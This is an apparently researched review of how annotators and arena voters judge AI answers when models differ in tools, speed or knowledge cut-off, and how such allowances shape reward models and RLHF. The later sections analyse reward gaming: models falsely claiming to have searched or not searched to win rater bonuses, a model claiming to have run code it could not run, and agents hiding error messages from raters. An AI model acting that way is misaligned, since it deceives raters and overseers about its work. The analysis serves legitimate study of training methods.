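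OpenAI also changed the contractors' priorities during the project, telling them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a model can't look up a date, guessing the exact day might get the better rating during labelling, while giving only the year might do better in the final evaluations.

WebGPT's annotators could tell that the model had used the web, because each answer came with passages from the pages it had visited. Nakano and colleagues told them to count a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, and to give unsupported information the most weight in the final rating. Under this standard, a model practically needed a search engine to get a good rating. For example, a correct opening date for the Clifton Suspension Bridge could count against an answer that gave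 no source, since few people know the date.

When Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with Reddit users' answers, they hired new contractors and gave them much shorter instructions that didn't mention AI. The contractors learned only that they would see a question and two answers, and that they had to judge accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used language models to simulate annotators and recruited 16 people to provide judgments for comparison. These people saw an instruction and two responses from "the AI system". The researchers suggested that they consider helpfulness, natural language, accuracy and their own taste, but left the decision to them. They also warned that AI responses are often repetitive and often contain invented information. This warning could have shaped annotators' beliefs about what AI can do, but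 it was not specific to the model they were judging.

The newest instructions are NVIDIA's, for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each request. The pool included models with 2 billion parameters and one with 340 billion. In the guidelines, the researchers told annotators that the responses came from different AI models, but did not name the models.

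| Instructions | What annotators saw | What they learned about the maker | What to do about its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (printed excerpts) | A request and several outputs | It was an AI model | No general rule |
| WebGPT, detailed | A question and two answers with references | It had used the web | Mark down unsupported claims |
| WebGPT, short | A question and two answers without references | Nothing | Accept answers that were correct at any time in the last ten years |
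| AlpacaFarm | An instruction and two responses | It was an AI system, and such systems often repeat themselves and make things up | Use their own judgment |
| HelpSteer3 | A request, often with earlier conversation, and two responses | The responses came from two AI models, which might lack web access and other abilities | Skip impossible tasks, and excuse old information if the response admits the limit |

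In AlpacaFarm's training data, the same model wrote both responses, so any allowance annotators made would have applied equally to both. In HelpSteer3, one model could be many times larger than the other, but annotators who wanted to allow for this would have had to guess which response came from the smaller model. Some voters on the public website Search Arena have compared a model that could search the web with one that couldn't, but none of these projects describes asking annotators to do so.

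### Tasks that need a missing tool

Wang and colleagues dealt with missing tools mainly by removing the tasks that required them. Annotators had to flag and skip any request that a model could not fulfil without internet access, files on a computer, the current date, or the ability to handle images, audio or video. One example was a request to summarise an article from its web address.

This rule removes the cases in which annotators would most understandably sympathize with a badly equipped model. It leaves questions that a model can answer from memory but could answer better with a search engine, such as when the Clifton bridge opened. NVIDIA's annotators could use a search engine, so they could have confirmed that both "8 December 1864" and "1864" were correct. An annotator who thought the day and month were important would choose the full date. If she considered the answers equally good,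 under the guidelines she was to slightly prefer the shorter one, the year. Her choice would not depend on whether the model had been able to search in either case.

Some parts of the guidelines do refer to what a model can do. To get full marks for correctness, a response had to complete the task "within the limits of the assistant's capabilities and intended usage". A response could also get full marks for helpfulness without doing what the user asked, if the request was impossible and the response gave useful context and reasons. But annotators who don't know which model they are judging have to work out its limits for themselves. One annotator might excuse a response that gives only the year because she thinks the model couldn't check the day, while another might assume any modern system could give the full date.

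### Answers that are out of date

A model's knowledge usually stops at the point when its developers collected its training data. The published instructions treat this limit in three ways.

To show their annotators what an inaccurate response looks like, Dubois and colleagues used the example of a model claiming in 2023 that Donald Trump was the current US president. A contractor following WebGPT's short instructions would have accepted that claim, because Nakano and colleagues listed Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden as valid answers to the question of who is president. They wanted contractors to be charitable about when the question was asked. The rule would also excuse errors caused by old training data, though that was not their reason for it.

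Wang and colleagues made the penalty for out-of-date answers depend on their wording. For example, a model might be asked how many times Spain has won the European football championship. "Three times" was out of date after Spain won again in July 2024, so annotators had to lower its correctness rating. If the response said that Spain had won three times "as of July 2021", they had to note that it was out of date but not penalise it for that. They also had to accept a refusal to name the 2024 winner if the model correctly explained that its knowledge ended before the tournament.

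This is a kind of allowance for training that annotators can make without knowing anything about the model's training. Two models with equally old data get different ratings if only one of them mentions the date. The rule therefore trains models to state that their answers may be out of date, which seems more useful than rewarding every model with old data. But annotators can't tell whether a model could have looked up the latest result, so one that could have, but didn't, would avoid the penalty by using the same words.

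### Scoring an output against expectations

In one of its evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI asked contractors to allow for difficulty. The models had to continue sentences respectfully, even when the opening words were rude, violent or sexual. Contractors gave each continuation a toxicity score from 0 to 2. They also scored its *relative* toxicity as −1 if it was less toxic than they would expect from the opening words, 0 if about as toxic, and 1 if more toxic.

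If a model writes a slightly rude continuation, the contractor rates it 1 for ordinary toxicity, whatever came before it. Its rating for relative toxicity might be −1 if the opening was a string of insults, because the contractor expected worse, but would be 1 if the opening was friendly.

OpenAI kept this allowance separate from the judgment of the output itself, so a researcher could use either score. The contractors could see how hard the task was by reading the opening words. Allowing for a lack of tools would be harder. To score an answer relative to what they would expect from a model without a search engine, they would need to know that the model had none and roughly how well such models usually do.

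### Can annotators set the context aside?

A developer who tells annotators the conditions under which an output was produced may still want them to judge only the output. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that annotators have trouble judging one aspect of an output separately from another, even when instructed to (*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*).

The researchers collected news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four language models, along with texts written by people. Online workers saw two outputs at a time and checked each for specific errors. To test their attention, the researchers sometimes included an output that a model had written for a different request. For example, a request for how to make sloe gin might be paired with advice on something else.

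Such an output is irrelevant, but it should be no more likely to contain false statements than any other output from the same model. The researchers told workers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, and specifically that correct but irrelevant information should pass. Workers still marked the misplaced outputs as factually wrong more often than the others, and found more self-contradictions in them. Their judgments of repetition, formatting and refusals to answer were not affected in the same way.

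Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers quickly formed a bad opinion of the response and then expected to find other faults. But some workers may have misunderstood what counted as a factual error. A description of a kettle below the specifications for a toaster looks false, even if everything it says about the kettle is true. Others may have rushed. Workers earned 60p for checking a pair of outputs, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. WebGPT's annotators spent about ten minutes on each comparison.

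This is reasonable evidence that context can affect judgments that should not depend on it, so an instruction to ignore a model's tools might also fail. However, unlike a response to the wrong question, which is an obvious failure, the lack of a search engine is not a fault in the output. The result doesn't tell us whether annotators who learned about missing tools would become more generous or more suspicious.

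### When a cautious answer sounds wrong

Hosking and colleagues also told the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and hid this from annotators. Online workers then marked factual errors in the outputs, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Outputs with factual errors, according to workers | According to the researchers |
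|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers found the most errors in the cautious outputs and the fewest in the authoritative ones, whereas the researchers found the opposite. We can be fairly confident that workers missed errors in authoritative writing. We can be less sure that the cautious outputs were more accurate, because the researchers' percentages are consistent with just 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs and 14 in 57 authoritative ones. The researchers also acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

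This could lower the ratings of a model that lacks a tool and admits it. "I think the bridge opened in 1864, but I can't check" gives the reader accurate information about how far to trust the date, but an annotator may take the hesitation as a sign that the date is wrong. NVIDIA's guidelines counteract this by excusing old information when a response mentions its limits. Hosking and colleagues produced their cautious outputs by asking models to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. This goes much further than mentioning a limit, so a short note about a cut-off date may not have the same effect.

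### How much do instructions change?

Instructions appear more effective in later work by NVIDIA. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) required annotators to explain their choices and used a language model to classify the explanations. Of these, 90.1% mentioned factors close to the qualities that the guidelines covered, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic qualities, such as matching the views in the user's request. The researchers concluded that their guidance to focus on substance had worked.

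People don't always know, or say, why they prefer something. Hosking and colleagues doubt that asking annotators for reasons will fully reveal their biases. An annotator who trusted an answer because it sounded confident would probably write that it was accurate. Annotators who have just read a list of approved criteria also have an incentive to explain their choices in those terms.

The explanations annotators gave for their preferences in HelpSteer3 suggest that some instructions have limited effect. Wang and colleagues told annotators that length should usually have no direct influence, yet 31.2% of the explanations contained words about length. Not all of these broke the rule, because annotators could use length to settle a tie and mark down a long answer for irrelevant details. The figure was 38.0% for coding tasks, which Wang and colleagues think is probably due to the extra guidelines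 for code.

Hosking and colleagues have more direct evidence that directing people's attention affects their ratings. Some of their workers looked for specific errors before giving an output an overall score, while others gave only the overall score. In almost every case, the errors were more closely related to the first group's overall scores. A developer that asks annotators to consider a model's tools might likewise lead them to give the tools more weight. Their ratings may then differ from those of people who know about the tools but aren't reminded to consider them.

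### Telling people how much work went into an output

None of these studies gave annotators the same output with different accounts of the tools, compute or model behind it, so they don't show whether an annotator who learned that a model had no search engine would rate its answer higher, lower or the same. The experiment with driving videos came closer because it changed what people saw of a car's ability, but it did not involve language models or tools.

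Experiments on human work suggest that perceived effort can affect ratings. In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) asked people to rate a poem, paintings and a suit of armour, and varied how long they said each had taken to make. People gave higher ratings when they thought the work had taken more time and effort, especially if its quality was hard to judge. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) got mixed results when they repeated the experiments with the poem and the paintings, so the effect may be less reliable than it first seemed.

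If the same tendency applies to AI, it could work against an allowance for difficulty. Suppose a rater learns that one model spent two minutes searching the web for the date of the Clifton bridge, while another answered from memory in a second. A rater following the effort heuristic would favour the first model's answer because it seems to have taken more effort, whereas a rater allowing for tool access would favour the second model's, because that model had less to work with. Information about compute could have the same effect. A rater might be impressed to learn that WebGPT wrote 64 answers and kept the best, although a developer might think a single attempt of the same quality deserved more credit.

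There are good reasons to doubt the effect would carry over fully. Time spent on a painting suggests care and sacrifice, but a computer sacrifices nothing by running longer. People may also see a slow program as inefficient. But Lambert remarks that users can think a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) is less intelligent if it replies too quickly. He gives no evidence for this, and a user's impression of a model's intelligence is different from a rating of its answer.

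Annotators who receive finished outputs can't see how long a model took, but those in a live conversation might notice. Lambert reproduces an early Anthropic interface in which a worker talks to a model and chooses between two replies. Unless the developer shows both replies at the same moment, the worker may learn something from the timing about how each model produced its answer, even if the developer didn't intend this.

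## Voters comparing models with and without web search

When people comparing AI answers on a public website want facts, they tend to prefer models that can search the web. However, nobody told these voters when one of the two models couldn't search, so their votes show how much a missing tool hurts a model's chances of being preferred, but not whether people would allow for it if they knew.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on a website of the same name over seven weeks in spring 2025. About 11,650 people from 136 countries took part. They asked their own questions and saw side-by-side answers from two anonymous models, drawn from a pool of 13. They could vote for either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad.

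These votes record personal preferences, and only the person who asked a question knows exactly what they wanted. Three experts also judged 100 of the comparisons and, leaving out ties, agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Taking search away and adding it

Nearly all comparisons on Search Arena are between two models that can search. To find out what search contributes, Miroyan and colleagues used two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, one with web search and one without. In Search Arena, the version without search faced search models from several companies. In Text Arena, the general chat section of the same website, the version with search faced only the version without it.

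| | Search Arena | Text Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents of the model without search | Various search models | The same model with search |
| Comparisons | 315 | 544 |
| Voters preferred the search model | 126 (40%) | 143 (26%) |
| Voters preferred the model without search | 90 (29%) | 156 (29%) |
| Ties | 99 (31%) | 245 (45%) |
| p-value for the difference | 0.009 | 0.244 |
| Looking up facts | Search ahead (p = 0.00006) | Search ahead (p = 0.012) |
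| Combining information from several sources | Search ahead (p = 0.092) | Search ahead (p = 0.095) |
| Summarising, translating or rewriting text | No p-value given | Search behind (p = 0.077) |

Excluding ties, search models won 58% of the votes in Search Arena and 48% in Text Arena. The overall p-values match one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.017 for Search Arena, which is still significant at the 5% level.

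The Search Arena figures probably understate how much Gemini lost by not having search. With search, it was one of the two strongest models on the site and won 66.7% of its comparisons. Without search, it won 42%, or 44% if each tie counts as half a win. The two versions may have faced a different mix of opponents, but it is hard to explain a fall of more than 20 percentage points that way. Gemini without search still beat some search models because it was a stronger model than several of them.

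The results for each kind of question are less certain. Miroyan and colleagues sorted the questions into eight main categories, and with that many tests, one p-value of 0.012 could be due to chance. It is still believable that search helps with looking up facts, because the advantage was much clearer in Search Arena. It also fits the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, where search raised the accuracy of Gemini models to about 90%.

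The decline on text processing is weaker evidence, since its p-value of 0.077 is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even before correcting for multiple tests. If the decline is real, it may be due more to layout than to search. In a sample of these answers, the model without search used lists and headings 74% of the time and the model with search 56%, though that difference was not significant either (p = 0.1).

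### What voters thought the models could do

Allowing for tool access changes a voter's choice only if she believes that the two models worked under different conditions. Voters in Search Arena had little reason to believe this, because they were using a separate tab on the website for models with web access. In a later announcement, King, Miroyan and Wu invite people to compare "search-augmented models", available by clicking a globe icon. A voter who took this description literally would have expected both models to search.

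Miroyan and colleagues say that Text Arena users typically assume that models have no outside information. This claim may be less reliable, because ChatGPT and other chatbots could already search the web by then. But a voter who expected both models to search, or neither, would still have thought them equally well equipped. Miroyan and colleagues did not ask voters in either arena whether they thought the models could search.

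The Search Arena result therefore doesn't show that people refuse to make allowances for a model without search. A voter who thinks both models can search will treat a missing fact as a failure to find it. For example, if she asks when the Clifton Suspension Bridge opened and one model replies only "1864", she has no reason to excuse the missing detail.

Some voters may have guessed that one model had no web search. Search Arena displayed clickable citations within the answers and an expandable list of references, so an answer with no links would have stood out. But voters may have explained the missing links differently. Those who thought the model couldn't search might have been more lenient, while those who thought it could have searched but didn't might have been stricter. The vote totals don't distinguish between these reactions.

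Voters were also asking questions that they wanted answered, so they had more reason to care about the output than about the model's ability or what the model should learn. Even a voter who knew that one model lacked web search might have chosen the more useful answer without making any allowance for that.

The Text Arena comparison is the better test of search itself. Both answers came from the same model and addressed the same question, and the researchers switched off the links in the search model's answers to keep them from influencing the vote. Miroyan and colleagues do not mention doing this in Search Arena, so the model without search may have lost there partly because its answers looked less well researched.

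### Citations as signs of tool use

Links are the most obvious sign that a model has used the web, and answers with more of them tend to win. Miroyan and colleagues measured this by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B) + β × d)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the overall scores of the two models, and d measures how many more sources A's answer cites than B's. The coefficient β measures how strongly citing more sources is associated with winning. If β is zero, the number of citations doesn't affect the prediction. The researchers standardised d, so one unit of d is not one citation.

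The same method works for other features of an answer. The last column of the table shows the formula's predicted win rate for an answer that is one unit ahead on a feature and otherwise evenly matched with the other answer.

| Feature | Coefficient | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of cited sources | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims whose citation supports them | 0.285 | 57% |
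| Claims whose citation is irrelevant | 0.273 | 57% |

The last two rows come from a smaller analysis of about 800 conversations. The researchers had a language model split each answer into claims, read the web page cited for each one, and decide whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones were. Contradictory citations had no significant effect, but a sample of this size could easily miss one.

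King and colleagues suggest that references make an answer feel credible even to people who don't click on them. This would explain why irrelevant citations do so well with voters, since a reader has to open a link to find out that it is irrelevant. Such a citation gives a false impression of what a model's research found, which is a milder problem than a model claiming to have used a tool it didn't have.

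Miroyan and colleagues stress that all of these coefficients are correlations. The formula gives each model its own score, so the result can't be due only to better models citing more. But a model may cite more sources when it finds more useful material, and voters may be responding to the material. Longer answers also have room for more citations, though an earlier analysis suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. Arena, which runs the website, analyzed about 7,000 votes and found that length and the number of citations both remained significant when it included them in the same statistical model, along with the types of source.

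The language model that checked the citations could also have made mistakes. Some citations it labeled irrelevant linked to pages on a related subject, or accompanied claims that differed only slightly from what the page said. A voter who found such a link helpful would not have been completely wrong.

If links win votes, they could account for much of the Search Arena result. A lead of 1.6 units in citations would be enough to raise a model's win rate from 50% to the 58% that search models achieved. Answers in Search Arena cited around six sources on average, so an answer with none could well be that far behind. This calculation is rough because it treats a correlation as a cause and applies it to an unusually large gap. Still, we can't attribute the 58% to better information alone.

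The preference for citations suggests that voters don't make allowances for models working without tools. If they did, they would be more impressed by a good answer that showed no sign of tool use. Instead, they seem to favour visible signs of research, which can be sensible when they can't check an answer themselves, but not when the link is irrelevant.

### Reading more of the web

Perplexity and OpenAI let developers set the "search context size", which controls how much web content the system retrieves and passes to the model. Miroyan and colleagues compared medium and high settings without telling voters which was which.

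For Perplexity's sonar-pro, the high setting had an average win rate of 63.9% and the medium setting 57.6% (p < 0.01). For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the difference between settings was not significant. The sonar-pro result is less secure than its p-value suggests, because both figures are averages against other models and the two versions may not have faced the same opponents. When Arena compared them directly in the earlier data, they were almost level, at 52% to 48%. Sonar, the cheaper basic model, beat the high setting of sonar-pro 60% of the time.

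After Miroyan and colleagues adjusted for answer length, citations and types of source, the scores of Perplexity's top models moved much closer together. So if the extra reading did help sonar-pro, voters may have noticed mainly because its answers were longer and cited more sources.

### Coding agents with different tools

Researchers can vary more conditions with coding agents, which write and run software over many steps. The strongest comparison is in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* by Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), because they assigned a tool at random. They studied more than 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source agent. In one experiment, they randomly assigned conversations to a version with a planning tool or a version without it. On complicated jobs, the version with the tool wrote a list of tasks, showed it to the user and ticked items off as it worked.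 Users could rate the agent's performance from one to five stars whenever it stopped.

Users were 3.1% more satisfied with the version that had the planning tool. Changing the underlying model made a bigger difference. Users were 7.8% less satisfied with GPT-5 at high reasoning effort than with Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks the researchers considered. Chen and colleagues suggest that users care more about the quality of the finished work than about how an agent reaches its goal.

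The planning result is fairly fragile. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, and the difference was significant only when the researchers added predicted ratings for the rest. Their best predictions correlated with real ratings at only 0.29. The method can correct for poor predictions, but it assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, even though users who left ratings had sent noticeably more messages.

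It is also unclear whether users were rewarding the visible plan or simply better work, since the version without the tool was 12.8% more likely to misunderstand them. Each conversation used only one version, so users had no second agent to compare it with and no reason to know that a planning tool was missing. As in Search Arena, the experiment measures how much a tool affects the judgments of people who don't know that others have it.

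### When voters can see how long a model takes

Most comparison websites hide differences in speed. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,604 votes from programmers who saw two code suggestions and accepted one with a keystroke. The researchers held back the faster suggestion until the slower one was ready, so programmers couldn't favour a model for being quick. But the longer programmers had to wait, the less likely they were to accept either suggestion.

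Cognition, the company behind the coding program Windsurf, did the opposite and let users vote for the first agent to finish without waiting for the other. In its *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*, which covers 40,000 votes from one week, several fast models beat slower and supposedly stronger ones. The most useful results compare reasoning settings of the same model. Gemini 3 Pro did better on low than on high, and GPT-5.2 did better on low than on medium. These models apparently lost votes when people had to wait for the extra compute.

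A programmer who doesn't want to wait gains directly from a fast answer, and nothing suggests that voters who preferred the quicker answer were giving the model credit for managing with less compute. Their preference does count against the idea that people are generally impressed by an AI system that takes longer. At least in programming, any such effect seems to be weaker than the dislike of waiting.

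Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells its own fast model, SWE-1.5, which did well in the ranking. Its post also gives no vote counts for the individual contests. The final results, in Devin's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026), look more conventional. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 1,098 points, ahead of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1,058) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1,015). The 83-point gap between Opus and Haiku means that Opus should beat Haiku about 62% of the time. Haiku's early lead over GPT-5.2 had shrunk to 4 points, well within the margin of error. The final table doesn't list reasoning settings separately, so we can't use it to check whether lower settings did better.

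### When people know that the tools differ

Participants in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) did know that the two systems they used, a coding agent and a chatbot, had different abilities. They found the agent more helpful and easier to use, and preferred it, even though they recognised that they understood their code less well when using it. Most wanted to be able to switch between the two.

Knowing that the chatbot could do less did not lead participants to favour it overall. But they were choosing an assistant for their own work, so they had no reason to make allowances for the weaker one. They might have given the chatbot extra credit if the researchers had asked how well each system did given what it could do.

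Newer data could show whether agents gain votes by doing more work. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes 6,858 votes by people who asked two unnamed agents to build a website and then tried both results. The websites fall into seven categories, including games, brand sites and data applications. Researchers could use the published records of each agent's steps to find pairs in which one agent made many more attempts or used more tools, and check which website won. The votes would still reflect only the finished websites unless the voters knew how each agent had worked.

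## How an allowance for difficulty passes into a reward model and into training

If a rater gives both answers in a comparison equal extra credit for hard conditions, the credit cancels out before it reaches the trained model. But if only one answer gets the credit, the reward model's scores change, and training can greatly enlarge the effect.

### Why an equal bonus disappears

Let x be a question, y an answer and r(x, y) the answer's score. Suppose a rater adds a bonus f(x) to every answer because the question is hard. She then compares

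[r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

As in the earlier bridge example, the bonus doesn't change the rater's choices, so it doesn't affect the reward model. A bonus for lacking a search engine also cancels out if neither model had one.

The bonus could still get into the reward model by another route, for example if raters score answers one at a time. But Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that it would not change the best policy. In RLHF, developers usually look for the policy that maximises

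average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the same model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the answer probabilities of the two policies have moved apart, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards unusual answers that the reward model scores badly wrong. The best policy is

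π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π(y | x) is the probability of giving answer y to question x. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to every score multiplies the top of the fraction by exp(f(x) / β), but it multiplies Z(x) by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives the full date of the Clifton bridge's opening half the time and the year alone the other half. If these answers score 3 and 2 respectively and β is 1, the best policy gives the full date 73% of the time. Scores of 13 and 12 produce the same percentage.

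The result also holds for policies that are not optimal, because f(x) adds the same amount to every policy's average score. This assumes that the policy does not influence which questions it gets. In a long conversation it might, and a model that received extra reward for hard questions could steer the user towards them.

The rater must also apply the bonus by adding it to the score. If she is instead more forgiving on hard questions, so that a one-point difference in quality counts for only half a point, she will pick the better answer 62% of the time instead of 73%, and the reward model will learn a smaller difference.

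### When only one answer gets the bonus

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer written with web search has a quality of 3 and an answer written without it has a quality of 2. The rater adds a to the second answer because its maker could not search. The chance that she picks the answer written with search is

logistic(3 − (2 + a)) = logistic(1 − a)

After enough of these choices, the reward model will learn a difference of 1 − a between the two kinds of answer, if it can tell them apart from their text. The last two columns of the table show how often the best policy would then give the first kind, if the reference policy gave each kind half the time.

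| Bonus a | Rater picks the answer with search | Learned difference in score | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | +1 | 73% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | −1 | 27% | 2% |

When the penalty β is 1, the policy gives each kind of answer as often as the rater prefers it. With a weaker penalty, the policy almost always gives the kind she moderately prefers. If a is 2 and the finished model has web search, it will have learned to write the kind of answer it would have given without search.

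Mixing comparisons in which the models had different access to search can also hide raters' preferences. Suppose raters compare the full date with the year alone many times. In half of the comparisons, only the model that gave the full date could search, so raters give the year alone a bonus of 2 and pick the full date 27% of the time. In the other half, both models could search, so raters give no bonus and pick the full date 73% of the time. A reward model that is given only the text will learn the average, 50%, and score the two answers equally, although raters had a clear preference in both situations.

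### Scores compared across questions

A bonus for hard questions can also affect training when each answer is rated on its own, not compared with another answer to the same question. *KTO* (2024) describes a method for training on individual answers that people have labelled good or bad. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up whenever an answer's quality plus her bonus exceeds 3. An answer of quality 2 then gets a thumbs-down on an easy question with no bonus and a thumbs-up on a hard question with a bonus of 1.5. Training will make the first answer less likely and the second more likely, although they are equally good.

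Developers have a practical reason to use this kind of feedback. In one *KTO* experiment, keeping only one answer to each question removed 72% of the training data, but the resulting model still did better than one trained on pairs with DPO.

Raters could also compare answers to two different questions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends this on theoretical grounds, because the answers will tend to differ more in quality and raters will identify the better one more reliably. But if a rater favours answers to hard questions, that preference would then affect the comparison data. This would not harm the policy if the reward model linked the preference entirely to the question. However, the reward model might instead reward wording that is common in answers to hard questions, such as "it is difficult to be certain", and the policy could learn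 to use that wording anywhere.

Developers sometimes train a model only on answers that score above a threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley–Terry score has no meaning as a probability until someone calibrates it, since the reward model's training data fix only the gaps between scores. A threshold could therefore favour some questions for no good reason, even if raters make no allowance. *RAFT* (2023) avoids this by having the model write several answers to each question and training it on the one with the highest score. Any bonus that depends only on the question does not change that ranking.

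A fixed standard has its own bias, towards easy questions. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a set of newly generated mathematical solutions. The set's creators had sampled the same number of solutions for every problem and kept only those with the correct final answer. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original collection, but 51.1% of them had no solutions in the new set, and the group supplied only 10.5% of its solutions.

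Tong and colleagues gave the model more attempts at hard problems, until every problem had the same number of correct solutions or the hard ones had more. Training on the new sets gave better results than the usual method. When a program can check the answers, this seems a better way to allow for difficulty than lowering the standard for hard problems, which would add wrong solutions to the training data. However, it takes more computing. The small model they used needed over 100 attempts per problem to solve 90% of a set of test problems at least once.

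### Rewards for excuses and for false claims

The reward model can also learn to give a bonus for claims about the conditions under which an answer was written. Suppose raters add 2 points when an answer includes a statement that the model could not search the web. The reward model cannot check whether the statement is true, so it learns to add 2 points whenever the statement appears. A model with web search could then look up the full date, falsely claim that it had no search engine, and score 5 instead of 3. The reward model would predict that raters prefer the answer with the false excuse 88% of the time.

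Real raters might mark such statements down rather than reward them, since the workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment found more errors in cautious answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100, mostly seeing several models' answers to the same question. Refusal language was at least as strongly linked to the ratings as text-based measures of qualities covered in an earlier survey, such as factual accuracy. This is a correlation, and refusing to help is different from answering while admitting a limit. The ratings also date from late 2023, and the raters had no instructions like NVIDIA's to excuse old information when a response states its limits. Annotators who follow such instructions could end up rewarding excuses.

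Raters who make no allowance and can't check an answer create the opposite problem. Suppose the earlier rater, who thinks a searched date is 90% likely to be right and a remembered one 60%, values a correct date at 4 points and a wrong one at 0. An answer that claims to come from a search is then worth 3.6 points to her, and one that admits relying on memory is worth 2.4. She will pick the answer that claims a search 77% of the time. A model without a search engine can therefore gain 1.2 points by pretending to have used one, much like the model in a later section that claimed to have run code when it had no code tool.

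She could try to correct this by adding a bonus when a model says it didn't search, but no bonus makes telling the truth the better choice for both models, because the rater can't tell whether the statement is true. If the bonus is below 1.2, a model without search still gains by claiming to have searched, and if it is above 1.2, a model that did search gains by saying it didn't. At exactly 1.2, neither model gains anything from telling the truth.

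Lang and colleagues prove a more general result about raters who see only part of what a model does. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policy that looks best to the raters. If that policy is not really the best, it must show deceptive inflation (making raters overestimate it more), overjustification (giving up some real value so that raters underestimate it less), or both.

In the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. If she isn't suspicious enough when the log shows no errors, the agent learns to hide error messages. If she is too suspicious of a short log, the agent learns to print a long one that she would rather not read. A model that adds unnecessary citations so that nobody doubts its research would be acting like the agent that prints the long log.

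Lang and colleagues also tried adjusting the training for what raters believe about the parts of an agent's work they can't see. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, they found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices could not show how much she valued each outcome. Developers would also need to know what real raters believe, whereas the simulations assumed the rater's beliefs were known.

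### Comparing like with like

The simplest remedy is to compare only answers to the same question from models with the same tools, so that any allowance for the question or the tools cancels out. However, these comparisons don't show how much search improves an answer. That may not matter if a model's tools never change, but a model that decides when to search needs to learn when searching is worthwhile.

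Comparing models that have the same tools does not stop false claims either. If neither model has a search engine and one falsely claims to have searched, a rater who can't check the claim will still tend to prefer its answer.

Developers could instead give the reward model a record of the tools, c, along with the question and answer, so that the score becomes r(x, y, c). In the mixed comparisons described earlier, the reward model could learn that raters picked the full date 27% of the time in one situation and 73% in the other. A bonus for a missing search engine would depend only on x and c, which are fixed before the model answers, so it would cancel in training just as f(x) does.

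This works only if c records which tools were available. If c records which tools the model used, a model that can search can earn the bonus by not searching.

The record would also let the developer catch a false claim of having searched. But if raters don't see the record, they will still prefer the answer that makes the false claim, and the reward model will learn the same preference. To prevent this, the developer would have to show raters the record or automatically penalise answers that contradict it.

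### Subtracting a typical score

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, had a model write several answers to each question before training. They scored these answers with the reward model and averaged the scores. During training, they subtracted that average from the score of each new answer to the same question.

The average is the same for every new answer to a question, so subtracting it doesn't change the best policy. It can make training less noisy, because the policy no longer gets a high score just for receiving an easy question. In four tests with GPT-4 as the judge, the new method won 21% to 39% of comparisons with standard training and lost 11% to 18%, and most of the rest were ties. Human judgments were generally more favourable, but the published table of them gives identical figures for two comparisons,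 so at least one set may be a mistake.

Shen and colleagues also say that their method gives less weight to hard tasks, which would be the opposite of an allowance. In their formula, the expected reward after subtraction is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the chance of a truly good answer, and 2p − 1 falls from 0.8 when p is 90% to 0.2 when p is 60%. But a low average reward does not mean that the policy learns little from a question, because it learns from the differences in reward between possible answers, which subtraction does not change.

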